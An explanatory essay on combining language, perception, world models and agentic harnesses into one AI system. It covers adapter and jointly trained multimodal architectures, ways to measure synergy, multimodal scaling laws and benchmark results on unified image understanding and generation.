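# Combining language, perception and agency in one AI system: what is still missing

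## The claim, the parts and what would count as more than their sum

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of mental work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system qualifies, partly because they define AGI differently. A council of experts at the World Economic Forum uses a definition limited to digital settings, where an AGI would perform tasks that require human-like cognition. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard in January 2026. Interviewed by Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he asked for every human cognitive capability, up to inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. A robot body is therefore one of the missing pieces under Hassabis's definition, though the council's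 doesn't require one.

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have come closest to this kind of generality, and some people who build or study them think that little is missing. The strongest version of this claim is that the parts of a general system already exist and lack only good connections between them. Some programs handle language, others turn images and sound into usable information, others predict how a situation will develop, and others pursue a goal through many steps. On this view, one or two advances in tool use and integration would turn these parts into a general system, because together they would do what none of them does alone.

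The claim has no known author in exactly that form, but similar claims are documented, and they differ from it in important ways. It also combines several assertions, and some could be false even if others are true. Someone could accept that the parts exist but deny that joining them adds much, or expect a great deal from joining them but doubt that the parts are good enough yet.

### The parts

A household problem can introduce the parts. A tenant comes home to cold radiators and wants the heating back on. The boiler's pressure gauge reads near zero, its display shows an error code, and there is a filling valve underneath.

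A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. Developers train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. In its basic form, the finished model handles only text. It takes in one string of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains. Its context window is the amount of input it can take into account at one time. An LLM trained on enough repair manuals can give sound advice about low boiler pressure, provided the tenant types in the gauge reading.

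A sensory model replaces the description the tenant would otherwise have to type. It turns images, sound, video or touch into representations, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that the rest of a system can use. Two photographs of the same gauge, taken from different angles, share hardly any pixels, but a good vision model gives them similar vectors. It can recover the position of the needle from the tenant's photograph, but it can't advise her about it.

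A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Given a boiler at 0.4 bar with its valve shut, and the action "open the valve for ten seconds", a good world model would return something like "1 bar, valve shut again". A system can use such predictions to plan, by comparing several actions before it takes any of them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, told an audience at Davos that he cannot imagine agentic systems without this ability (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Hassabis also thinks world models are essential. He regards video generators as a step towards them, since a program that can produce twenty seconds of realistic video must have captured something of how liquids and objects behave, but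 he concedes that the physics in such videos is not accurate.

People disagree about whether an LLM already contains a world model. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* conjectures that it does not, and that LLMs owe their performance to memorising very abstract rules about how symbols behave. If this is right, the language model lacks at least one item on the list of existing parts, the world model, and somebody has to build it separately.

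The agentic core is the part that holds a goal, chooses actions, reads their results and decides what to do next. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, says that a plain LLM turns an input into an output, whereas an agentic system acts, observes what happened and adapts. He describes the step from the first to the second as closing the loop. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. An agentic core that controlled a motorised valve could open the valve briefly, check the gauge, open it again, stop at the right pressure, reset the boiler and wait to see whether the radiators warm up.

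In many current agents, no separate network does this job. The LLM proposes each next step, and ordinary software around it, the harness, runs the loop and manages what the model sees and remembers. To use outside software, the model issues a tool call, a structured request that the harness passes to that software. The harness then returns the result to the model. The RLHF Book lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* gives the example of a coding agent that chains many such calls, reading files, editing them and running tests, to answer a single user request. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey, includes even more under agency: reasoning, reflection and retrieval for better decisions, then tools and robots, then the interaction of several agents. The "parts" in the claim are therefore best understood as functions, since one network may perform two of them and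 one function may be split between a network and a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training, though it often appears in lists of parts. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actions with higher rewards more likely. In a simulated boiler room, the reward might be 1 when the radiators warm up and 0 otherwise, and no human would need to demonstrate the repair. Hassabis cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch, as his laboratory's best past work on systems that learn from experience. He adds that games are much easier than the real world and that nobody yet knows whether the technique will work there.

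### Three ways of joining them

Now suppose the tenant photographs the boiler and asks what to do. The system must combine a vision model with a language model, and its builders have three options.

They can connect the two models through calls. The models stay separate, exchange text or other messages, and are not changed by the exchange. The LLM requests a description of the photograph, the vision model returns "pressure gauge at 0.4 bar, error code on display, valve below", and the LLM recommends opening the valve. This arrangement is easy to set up, either model can be replaced without changing the other, and a person can read every message between them. Its weakness is that the LLM has only the information about the photograph that the messages contain. If the photograph also shows a damp patch on the wall behind the boiler, but the description omits it, the LLM will advise the tenant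 to refill a leaking system. It could have requested a second description, this time of the wall, but nothing in the first one indicated a need for it.

Joining by adapter removes the written description. A small trained network, the adapter, translates the vision model's vectors into the kind of vectors in which the LLM encodes its own tokens. The LLM then processes the photograph as if it were part of the prompt. The builders can leave both large models unchanged and train only the adapter, on pictures paired with text. The damp patch might now get through even though nobody has put it into words. But if the training pairs were pictures with short captions that never mentioned walls, nothing in the training pushed the adapter to preserve that detail.

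Joining by training integrates the parts most fully. One network learns all the functions together from mixed data, so information doesn't have to pass between separate parts. An early example is Gato, which Google DeepMind (2022) trained on text, images and records of agents acting in simulated and real environments. Gato treats all of these as sequences of tokens. To act, it produces the tokens of an action one at a time, and software decodes them and sends the action to the environment. The environment returns a new observation, and the process repeats. At each step, Gato can draw on what has happened so far, up to a context window of 1,024 tokens. A boiler network built this way would learn from manuals, photographs and recordings of repairs, and would return either a sentence or a command to the valve. The damp patch could influence its output at every stage of processing. However, the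 builders need data for every function, and changing any one function may require retraining the whole network.

Google has committed to joining by training, at least for the senses. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his laboratory made Gemini multimodal from the beginning, able to handle images and video, and that it plans to merge everything into one model. Such a model can still make tool calls, so a single product may connect vision to language by training and connect to its calculator, browser and calendar by calls. Anyone who expects the decisive advance to come from tool use is relying mostly on calls, the loosest of the three connections.

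### Relatives of the claim

Hassabis did much to popularise the phrase "one or two breakthroughs". He was responding to a sceptic's complaint, put to him by Kantrowitz, that the industry has piled scaffolding and orchestration on top of LLMs, and that a model can search the web with a tool yet will not remember what it learns there. Hassabis replied that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He expected them in continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after deployment, without losing existing abilities), in memory, in context windows that keep only the important things, and in long-term reasoning and planning. He did not list tool use, although the question had mentioned it.

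Some of what Hassabis said favours the joining view. He is sure that large foundation models, the big general-purpose networks that include LLMs as their best-known kind, will be a key component of the final system, and he leaves open whether they will be the only one. He also likes hybrids. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of moves, and AlphaEvolve combines LLMs with evolutionary methods to discover new knowledge. But the gaps he names are largely inside the parts. Connecting a model to a better camera does not make it learn if its weights stay fixed after training. Hassabis wants a technique that "actually changes the model over time", and he says that nobody has solved this problem.

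The number is also too uncertain to rely on heavily. He listed about four gaps but spoke of one or two breakthroughs, so at least one breakthrough would have to close more than one gap. He also allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, and placed himself in the other camp only "if you were to push me". In a panel discussion that the World Economic Forum recorded the same month, he spoke of "one or two missing ingredients", but meant what a system would need to pose new scientific questions. Kahn's account from Davos adds learning from few examples to the list of gaps. Other researchers think much more is missing. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcast behind Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

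In January, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away; by October 2026 he expected it within two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces part of his growing confidence to the progress of agents that use tools and carry out multistep tasks. This gives the claim some indirect support, but it rests on Hassabis's own impression of the agents, and he has a professional stake in the outcome.

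A stronger version of the claim holds that no further breakthroughs are needed. After OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Stratechery considered the argument that AGI had appeared in early 2025 in the form of a harness, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The harness has the model write copious notes into files and can later read them back into the context window, so a model with frozen weights can stay on task and resume it after a break. The notes are a crude memory, produced by integration alone. Stratechery's author nevertheless does not consider Astra AGI, because its weights do not update with experience. He had encountered the same limit with Claude, which relied on what it had learned in training and kept advising him to delay buying computer memory because prices were sure to fall soon. The two positions differ on whether written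 notes can substitute for learning.

An argument from human psychology explains why joined parts should strengthen one another, which neither of these related ideas does. The argument has circulated since 2023 among people who build and study language model agents, and it has four steps.

1. An LLM by itself resembles a person with a superb automatic command of language but without goals, executive function, memory for events or senses.
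2. Fairly simple software can supply each of these from outside.
3. In people, these capacities make one another more effective, and the same dependencies will hold in the assembled system.
4. Every improvement to one part therefore raises the value of the others, and progress compounds.

Executive function is the psychologists' term for directing one's own thinking by setting a goal, checking progress, noticing when one is stuck and trying something else. With a plain chatbot, the user does this work by choosing the goal, writing the prompt, judging the answer and trying again if it is poor. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, moved the work into a script that has the LLM divide a goal into subgoals and act on one of them, then calls the LLM again to judge whether the subgoal has been reached. Episodic memory, or memory for events, came from a searchable store. The program saves a text record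 of each step, finds the records most similar to the present situation and pastes them into the context window. HuggingGPT, from the same year, gave ChatGPT a form of sight and hearing. It provided written descriptions of specialised models in a public library, and ChatGPT chose which to call to interpret images and sound.

The argument depends most on the third step, and the boiler example shows how it is meant to work. A memory search on "heating is off" returns every cold evening on record, most of them irrelevant. Executive function improves memory by narrowing the search. The system first works out that the pressure is falling, then searches for earlier pressure drops and finds that a leaking joint caused the last one. Memory also helps executive function, because a context window that holds only the two relevant episodes distracts the model less than one that holds everything. Both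 improve perception. A system that checks its own results can notice that a reading of 40 bar is absurd and take a second photograph, and a system that remembers can avoid the vision model that misread the gauge last time. When an action is risky, the system can use all of these abilities together by predicting the outcome, recalling similar cases and looking for more evidence before it decides.

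Developers now routinely build harnesses of this kind, which bears out the first half of the argument. The third step rested on an analogy with the brain. In a brain, the capacities develop together and experience shapes the connections between them over a lifetime, whereas an LLM and its memory store exchange short passages of text through a simple, hand-written interface. Sceptics inferred that the connections themselves would have to be learned, and that a single network trained as a whole might succeed first. Engineers who had joined such parts before LLMs existed agreed that the work had been extremely difficult. Defenders replied that it was difficult because the components were narrow, and that a fairly general component can cope with untidy input from the others. The programs of 2023 did not settle the matter, as they got stuck in loops, drifted from their goals and accomplished little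 that was useful. Every mechanism in the third step can also make the system worse. An irrelevant memory can mislead a planner, and a misread gauge can send a sound plan wrong. Finding out whether the gains outweigh the losses requires measurement, and therefore a definition of the gain.

### Three tests

"More than the sum of its parts" has several meanings, and a system may meet one but not another. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks like the boiler problem, a system with only the language model solves 40 and one with only the perception model solves 10. A system with neither returns default answers and gets 5 right by luck.

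The weakest test is whether the whole beats its best part, which here means scoring above 40%. This is the comparison that matters to a buyer deciding whether the combined product is worth having. Passing it is weak evidence of synergy, because a part that adds a few successes of its own will raise the total without improving the other part.

The interaction test removes those separate contributions. The interaction term is

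P(both) − P(A alone) − P(B alone) + P(neither),

where each P is the share of tasks that the system in question solves. P(neither) comes back in at the end because the lucky 5% sits inside both single scores, so that subtracting both removes it twice. In the example the language model adds 35 points to the baseline and perception adds 5, which makes 45% the score to expect if the two simply add up.

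| Score with both parts | Beats the best part (40%)? | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | no | −7 points |
| 43% | yes | −2 points |
| 45% | yes | 0 |
| 70% | yes | +25 points |

At 43%, the joined system does better than either part alone, but the parts interfere slightly with each other. At 70%, they help each other, as rearranging the formula shows. The language model adds 35 points without perception (from 5% to 40%) and 60 points with it (from 10% to 70%). The difference, 25 points, is the interaction term. This very nearly matches the argument from psychology, in which each capacity raises the value of the others.

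A positive interaction term also rules out a simpler explanation, that the system only sends each task to the right part. Critics of Gato compared it to a disk drive full of specialised models, from which the user picks the right file for each job. Suppose such a drive had a perfect switchboard that sent every task to a part that could do it. If the language model solves 40 tasks and perception solves 10, and the 5 tasks solved by luck are in both groups, the switchboard can solve at most 40 + 10 − 5 = 45 tasks. At 45 the interaction term is zero, so dispatching alone cannot make it positive, at least where each part reliably passes or reliably fails a given task.

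Real models are less consistent and may fail a task on one attempt and pass it on another. The strongest test therefore uses kinds of task on which every part scores zero, however often it tries. If the whole system succeeds on them, combining the parts has created a new ability rather than improved an existing one. Having a robot move a cup to the spot marked by an arrow drawn on a photograph would be a fair candidate, provided that none of the robot's components could do anything with the arrow. On such tasks the three other quantities in the formula are zero and the interaction term equals the whole system's score, so a system that passes this test also passes the two easier ones on the same tasks.

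Passing the interaction test likewise guarantees passing the best-part test, but only if neither part does harm by itself. If perception alone scored 2%, below the 5% of a system with neither part, the expected score from adding the parts' separate effects would be 37%. A joined system that scored 38% would then have a positive interaction term of one point and still do worse than the language model alone, which scores 40%.

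### What the interaction term misses

Whether the joined system shows synergy can depend on the scale. The calculation above adds percentages, but it would be as reasonable to multiply odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The language model raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 12.7, and perception raises them from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of about 2.1. If the two effects simply multiply, the joined system should solve about 58% of the tasks. A system that solves 50% therefore shows synergy in percentage points (+5) but interference in odds, and neither scale is the true one. A result of 70% counts as synergy on both, which is a reason to trust large effects more than small ones.

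Ceiling effects also distort the measure. If the language model alone had scored 90%, perception alone 60% and the baseline 10%, the baseline plus the two parts' gains over it would come to 140%, and even a joined system with a perfect score would have an interaction term of −40 points. A benchmark cannot show synergy, even if it exists, when the parts alone already score near the maximum.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Suppose perception makes no difference on purely verbal tasks, so the synergy term is zero there, while on tasks that need both perception and language, each part alone scores zero and the combined system scores 60%. The same system would then have a synergy term of 6 points on a benchmark where one task in ten needs both parts, and 54 points where nine in ten do. An honest report of synergy has to state what share of the tasks required both parts and who chose that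 share.

A test can also easily make a part score zero by withholding information it needs. A language model asked about a photograph it hasn't been given will fail, but that failure is unrelated to how well the parts have been joined. Adding the photograph then appears to create a new ability. A fairer control would give the language model the best description of the picture that a person could write, with the same amount of computation and the same number of attempts as the joined system.

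The term is also subject to chance, because it combines the errors of four measured scores. If each system is tested on its own random sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of the term in the example is about 8 points, so the +25 is clearly distinguishable from chance but the −2 is not. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 6,000 tasks per system. Running all four systems on the same tasks usually helps, but a difference of two or three points on a small benchmark is not convincing evidence either way.

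Finally, how builders join the parts determines whether anyone can carry out the tests. If the parts are joined by calls, an experimenter can switch one off and run the benchmark again. She can do nearly the same with an adapter, as long as the builders left the large models unchanged. A network like Gato has no separate part to switch off, because the same weights serve every function. She can delete the images from its input, but that only shows how the joined network performs without them. To find out how well a network trained on text alone would do, she has to train one.

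## Joining vision and sound to a language model

Most systems that can discuss a photograph began as two separate networks, one trained on pictures and the other on text, and their builders joined them with an adapter. Flamingo, which DeepMind presented in 2022, and LLaVA, a simpler academic system from 2023, set a pattern that many later systems follow.

### A photograph's path through an adapter system

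Software first shrinks the tenant's photograph of her boiler to a fixed size and cuts it into square patches. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide, which are common sizes. That makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

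The vision encoder turns these lists into 256 vectors. Its attention mechanism lets each patch's vector take in information from the others, so the vector for the patch with the needle also reflects the dial around it. LLaVA took its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. The training moved each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

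In LLaVA's first version, the adapter that translates these vectors for the language model is a single linear projection,

h = Wz + b,

where z is the encoder's vector for one patch, h is the vector that the language model receives, and the matrix W and the vector b hold the trained values. If z has 1,000 entries and h has 4,000, W has 4 million values, against several billion in the language model. The 256 translated vectors enter the LLM alongside the tenant's question, as if they were 256 extra words, and the LLM produces its answer one token at a time.

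LLaVA's training had two stages. In the first, the LLM received the translated vectors of a picture and had to predict the caption. The training procedure traced each error back through the LLM to the projection's W and b, the only values it changed. The second stage trained both the projection and the LLM on conversations about pictures and left the encoder unchanged. Flamingo kept both the encoder and the LLM frozen throughout and used a bigger adapter. One module condensed the image into a small, fixed number of vectors, and new layers between the LLM's existing ones let the LLM use those vectors when processing text.

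The photograph loses information on its way to the LLM, most obviously at the first step. If the phone's picture is 4,000 pixels wide, shrinking it to 224 reduces a needle ten pixels wide to about half a pixel, and no later stage can reliably recover its position. Builders can keep more pixels, but then the LLM has more patches to process. The encoder loses information more selectively, because CLIP's training rewarded whatever helps to tell one caption from another, and the exact angle of a needle rarely does. Interpreting pictures relies on high-level meaning, while drawing them needs richer detail, as *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains. Many designers of networks that do both therefore use a CLIP-like encoder for interpreting and a different one for drawing.

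The projection maps each vector to a longer one, so it can preserve all the information in the original, but short captions still limit what the LLM learns to use.

Sound is connected to a language model in the same way, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder and short slices of a recording in place of image patches. In both cases, the language model matters a great deal. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports that an LLM's scores on text predict how well a vision-language system built on it will perform, accurately enough to choose the LLM without trial runs.

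### One network for pictures, sound and text

Joint training has to overcome a mismatch. A language model predicts tokens from a fixed list, and pictures don't come as tokens.

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, converts images into tokens using vector quantization, which *CLEAR* (2026) describes as a way to put images and text in one shared token space. A separate network, the tokenizer, encodes each small region of the image as a vector and finds the nearest entry in a learned codebook, whose number becomes the token. Text and image tokens form a single sequence, and Chameleon learns to predict the next token of either kind. To generate an image, it predicts image tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels.

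Converting pictures and sound into tokens from a fixed codebook loses detail. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) encoded a picture of 256 by 256 pixels as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token carries 13 bits, so the picture shrinks from about 197,000 bytes to under 1,700. When they ran an image classifier on the reconstructed pictures, its accuracy fell by less than two points from 81.6%, but it fell by about 12 points with a coarser tokenizer that used 256 tokens per picture. They also tokenized speech, at 50 tokens a second from a codebook of 2,000. A speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 2.0% to 2.3% on one collection of recordings and from 3.6% to 9.1% on another. The second increase is hard to reconcile with their remark that very little information is lost.

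Transfusion, also from Meta in 2024, leaves pictures as continuous numbers and trains the network on two tasks at once. With text, the network predicts the next token. With pictures it learns diffusion: the training procedure adds random noise to a picture, and the network has to estimate that noise. It can then draw by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. One loss covers both tasks:

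L = −Σ log p(wₖ | all that precedes wₖ) + λ · E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, all that precedes the picture)‖²

The first term is large when the network gives a low probability to the actual next token, wₖ. In the second, xₜ is the picture with noise ε mixed in to degree t, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise. The error is the squared distance between ε and ε̂, and E averages it over random choices of noise and degree. λ sets how much an error in predicting the noise counts relative to an error in predicting the next token. Training on both terms adjusts the same weights, so each task can help or hinder the other.

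BAGEL, which ByteDance released in 2025, reduces the conflict by using separate weights to generate images. Each layer has two sets of weights, called experts. One processes text and the images the model is interpreting, and the other processes the image it is generating. Attention still covers the whole sequence, so at each layer, a patch of the unfinished image can use information from the request and any earlier image.

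In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied how much the tasks of interpreting and drawing pictures should share. They tested several layouts built on the same small LLM of 1.7 billion weights, without a pretrained vision encoder, and trained the networks to do one task or both.

| Layout | Training | Reading text in pictures | Vision-centred tasks | Drawing what was asked (GenEval2) | Appeal of drawings (HPSv3) |
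|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | separate | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All weights shared | joint | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| All pictures in their own branch | separate | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| All pictures in their own branch | joint | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Only drawn pictures in their own branch | joint | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

When interpreting and drawing pictures shared all weights, learning to draw made the network slightly better at interpreting, but its drawings became less appealing. The effect reversed when all pictures had their own branch. The last layout, which resembles BAGEL's, avoided both losses. Wu and colleagues had no versions of it trained separately on each task for comparison. However, its interpreting half works almost exactly like the fully shared network trained only to interpret, and the layout scored 1.7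 points higher than that network on vision-centred tasks. The training data may explain some of this improvement, because they added a picture-repair task for this layout alone.

### The mixed-modal scaling law

Aghajanyan and colleagues had already tried to predict when sharing pays. They ran more than 250 training experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and pictures, both singly and in pairs. For a single kind, they described the network's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by a formula already in use for text:

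L(N, D₁) = E₁ + A₁/N^α₁ + B₁/D₁^β₁

N is the number of weights and D₁ the number of training tokens. E₁ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the penalty for a finite network and the third the penalty for finite data. A₁, B₁, α₁ and β₁ are constants that the researchers obtain by fitting the formula to many training runs. For a network trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, the law becomes

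L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The bracket averages the losses of two separate networks of size N, one for each kind of data. C, the synergy term, is the most that the joint network can gain from what the two kinds have in common. The last two terms measure competition, which shrinks as the network and the data grow. C, A, B, α and β are again constants, fitted separately for each pair of data types.

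The joint network beats the average of the separate ones when

C > A/N^α + B/D^β, where D = D₁ + D₂.

Each competition term must therefore be smaller than C by itself. A network with fewer than (A/C)^(1/α) weights can't reach synergy with any amount of data, and a dataset with fewer than (B/C)^(1/β) tokens is too small for a network of any size. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, and the number needed to reach the boundary is smallest when the size term equals Cβ/(α+β) and the data term equals Cα/(α+β).

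With invented constants C = 0.2, A = 20, B = 30 and α = β = ¼, the network needs at least 100 million weights and about 500 million tokens of data. The crossing that takes the least compute is at (20/0.1)⁴ = 1.6 billion weights and (30/0.1)⁴ = 8.1 billion tokens, where each competition term is 0.1. A network 16 times as large, with 16 times the data, would halve both terms, so C would exceed their sum by 0.1.

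For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that a joint network would need the least compute to overtake two separate networks at 28.35 billion weights and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a joint network of 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did overtake them. This was a good test of the law, since they had fitted it on networks of at most 6.7 billion weights. The comparison was also demanding, because the two separate networks had twice as many weights between them. But the test covered only one pair of data types at one size.

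Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, object that multimodal scaling laws are based on the amount of each kind of data and leave out how much of it is paired. They trained a small network on pictures of four digits and recordings of four spoken digits. The network had to give four answers: one found only in the picture, one only in the recording, one in both, and the last digit of the sum of a pictured and a spoken digit. Neither input alone gave any information about the fourth answer. Unpaired pictures and recordings improved the first three answers but never the fourth, which stayed at chance until the data contained about 2,900 different pairs and the network had processed pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. If all the pairs came early in training, the network learned to add the digits but later lost the ability.

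The word "synergy" therefore covers two effects. The speech and text in the test at 30 billion weights came from separate collections, so the gain was transfer, in which training on one kind of data improved predictions about the other. Ma and Narayanan's sum is much closer to the strongest test of a joined system, which is whether it has an ability that neither part has. Their result suggests that more unpaired data won't produce such an ability, although their tasks were small classification problems.

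### Early or late fusion

Shukor and colleagues asked whether a separate vision encoder is worth having. They trained 457 networks from scratch, comparing late fusion, which uses a separate encoder, with early fusion, which feeds raw image patches through a single linear layer into the main network. With equal computing budgets, the two designs reached nearly the same loss, though early fusion was slightly ahead at small sizes and late fusion needed more weights. After further training on questions about pictures, early-fusion networks with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 46.8 for late-fusion ones.

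Late fusion is attractive mainly because it can reuse an existing LLM, and training from scratch gives up that advantage. In a separate experiment, Shukor and colleagues started some networks from an LLM already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Networks trained from scratch caught up with these on captions within 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and illustrated documents.

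Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use the same terms to describe timing. All their networks have a pretrained vision encoder, and "late" fusion means that images are introduced only after long training on text alone. With 56 billion training tokens in total, late fusion gave lower loss on captions, but its advantage shrank from 0.159 at 300 million weights to 0.095 at a billion. The most extreme schedule, which ended with captions alone, severely harmed language performance, raising the smaller network's text loss from 3.41 to 6.31. A schedule that kept some text in the final phase achieved more than half of the caption gain and raised the text loss only to 3.53.

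The lower caption loss did not lead to consistently better scores on vision benchmarks, so Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion. Their largest network had 3.5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. They also estimated how much training on one kind of data helps with another. For predicting captions, a token of plain text was worth only about 1.3% as much as a caption token. Transfer was much higher for documents that mix text and pictures. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise found that visual and language data complement each other in networks trained from scratch on text, video and captioned images.

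### Does drawing help a network to see?

A network that both interprets and draws pictures can directly test whether joining these abilities improves each of them. Understanding the request might help it draw better, and sketching the situation first might help it answer a hard visual question.

In *RealUnify*, Shi, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 tasks to find out. In 600 of them, the network has to reason before it draws. For instance, it has to work out what a short program would print and then draw the result. The other 400 are multiple-choice questions that a sketch should make easier, such as questions about a picture cut into shuffled pieces. They tested 12 unified networks directly and, where possible, in two explicit steps, either solving in words and then drawing, or drawing and then answering. They also tested six specialists, three for each skill. The table gives percentages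 of correct results.

| System | Reason, then draw: direct | In two steps | Answer with a sketch: direct | In two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 32.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 | 35.8 |
| OneCAT | 37.5 | 39.0 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 63.0 | – | 31.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | – | – | 54.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-Image-1 | – | 72.7 | – | 31.8 |

BAGEL's score rose by 15 points when it had to put its reasoning into words before drawing, and on the programming tasks it rose from 7% to 40%. The network could often work out the answer, but it did not use it in the drawing unless it first put the answer into text. Two separate models connected by calls would pass information in much the same way. Two specialists connected like this outperformed every unified network. The best unified network, Nano Banana, scored only 0.8 points higher than the best image specialist working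 alone.

Results were worse on the sketching tasks. Every network given the two-step test lost accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 54.8% to 31.8% when it relied on pictures drawn by GPT-Image-1. That pair performs worse than its better component, so it fails the weakest of the three tests.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, the specialists are large commercial models and most of the unified networks are small open ones, so size and training data may explain much of the gap. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the drawings, including those made from instructions it had written. Human judges broadly confirmed its scores for four unified networks, but Shi and colleagues report no human check for the pair of specialists.

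*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) removes much of the first problem by comparing each unified network with the vision-language model it was built from. The unified versions generally did worse, except on tasks that involve transforming a picture. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) also found that specialists were better at understanding, although commercial unified networks beat image-only systems at drawing. Understanding seems to help drawing more than the reverse.

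*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) attributes the small benefit of sketches more to networks' difficulty in using them than to poor drawing. Current networks struggled even when given correct sketches. Better drawing can even do harm for a while, because crude sketches act as noise, while plausible but wrong ones mislead. Only a network that is good at both drawing and using sketches benefits steadily. RealUnify's examples are a little more hopeful, since BAGEL solved some problems once it had the correct intermediate picture.

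Training a network both to understand and to generate images can help even if it never sketches while answering. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) trained networks to draw depth maps and object outlines, and they became better at comparing distances and recognising which objects were present. Wu and colleagues found similar gains in three fields where the two skills rely on the same knowledge. In geometry, learning to draw diagrams raised the score on one set of problems from 59.9 to 65.4. In a control, the network learned to describe the same diagrams in words instead and scored 63.6, so about two thirds of the gain came from seeing more diagrams. Describing helped slightly more than drawing on a second geometry set, but drawing helped more on two broader mathematics tests.

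Wu and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to comparing models joined by training with models joined by calls. Starting from the same network and the same examples, they built one system that planned and carried out picture edits in a single pass, and another in which a planner sent written instructions to a separate editor. The single network scored higher on both benchmarks, by 18.9% to 16.7% on RISEBench and by 68.3 to 66.5 on KRIS-Bench. On RISEBench, which has 360 tasks, the lead amounts to eight more successes, which chance could easily produce, though Wu and colleagues call the advantage clear.

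Developers can at least combine the skills with little loss in performance. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (2026) added image generation to an already trained vision-language model and kept 99.8% of its performance in understanding. The two skills can therefore coexist in one model, but combining them may still add nothing beyond what each provides separately.

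### Gemini Omni

Google has gone furthest in public with the idea of a single network for all media. Gemini Omni, introduced in May 2026, accepts text, images, audio and video in any combination, but so far it produces only video. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026), images and audio as separate outputs are to follow "in time", and clips from the first version, Omni Flash, were limited to ten seconds at launch. Users can revise a clip by conversation or make an avatar with their own face and voice. Google has held back general speech editing while it studies how to offer it responsibly. In an August post on Google's blog, *Omni experts share what excites them most about the model*, Lanquist (2026) still described Omni as a model "that lets you create anything from any input".

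Google claims that Omni has a better grasp of forces such as gravity and the flow of liquids, draws on Gemini's knowledge of the world, and keeps characters and scenes consistent from one edit to the next. At launch Google published neither benchmark scores nor the architecture, as The Next Web noted, so outsiders could not check how the parts connect. A clip that explains protein folding accurately might come from one jointly trained network or from a language model that writes a detailed script for a video generator. Users could judge the physics and the consistency for themselves, because Google began releasing Omni Flash the same day in the Gemini app, Google Flow, YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app.

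### The case against gluing

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks this line of work leads away from general intelligence. In his essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, he predicts that models built by joining separate modalities (kinds of data, such as text or images) will not reach human level in the near term, at least if that level includes physical skills such as repairing a car.

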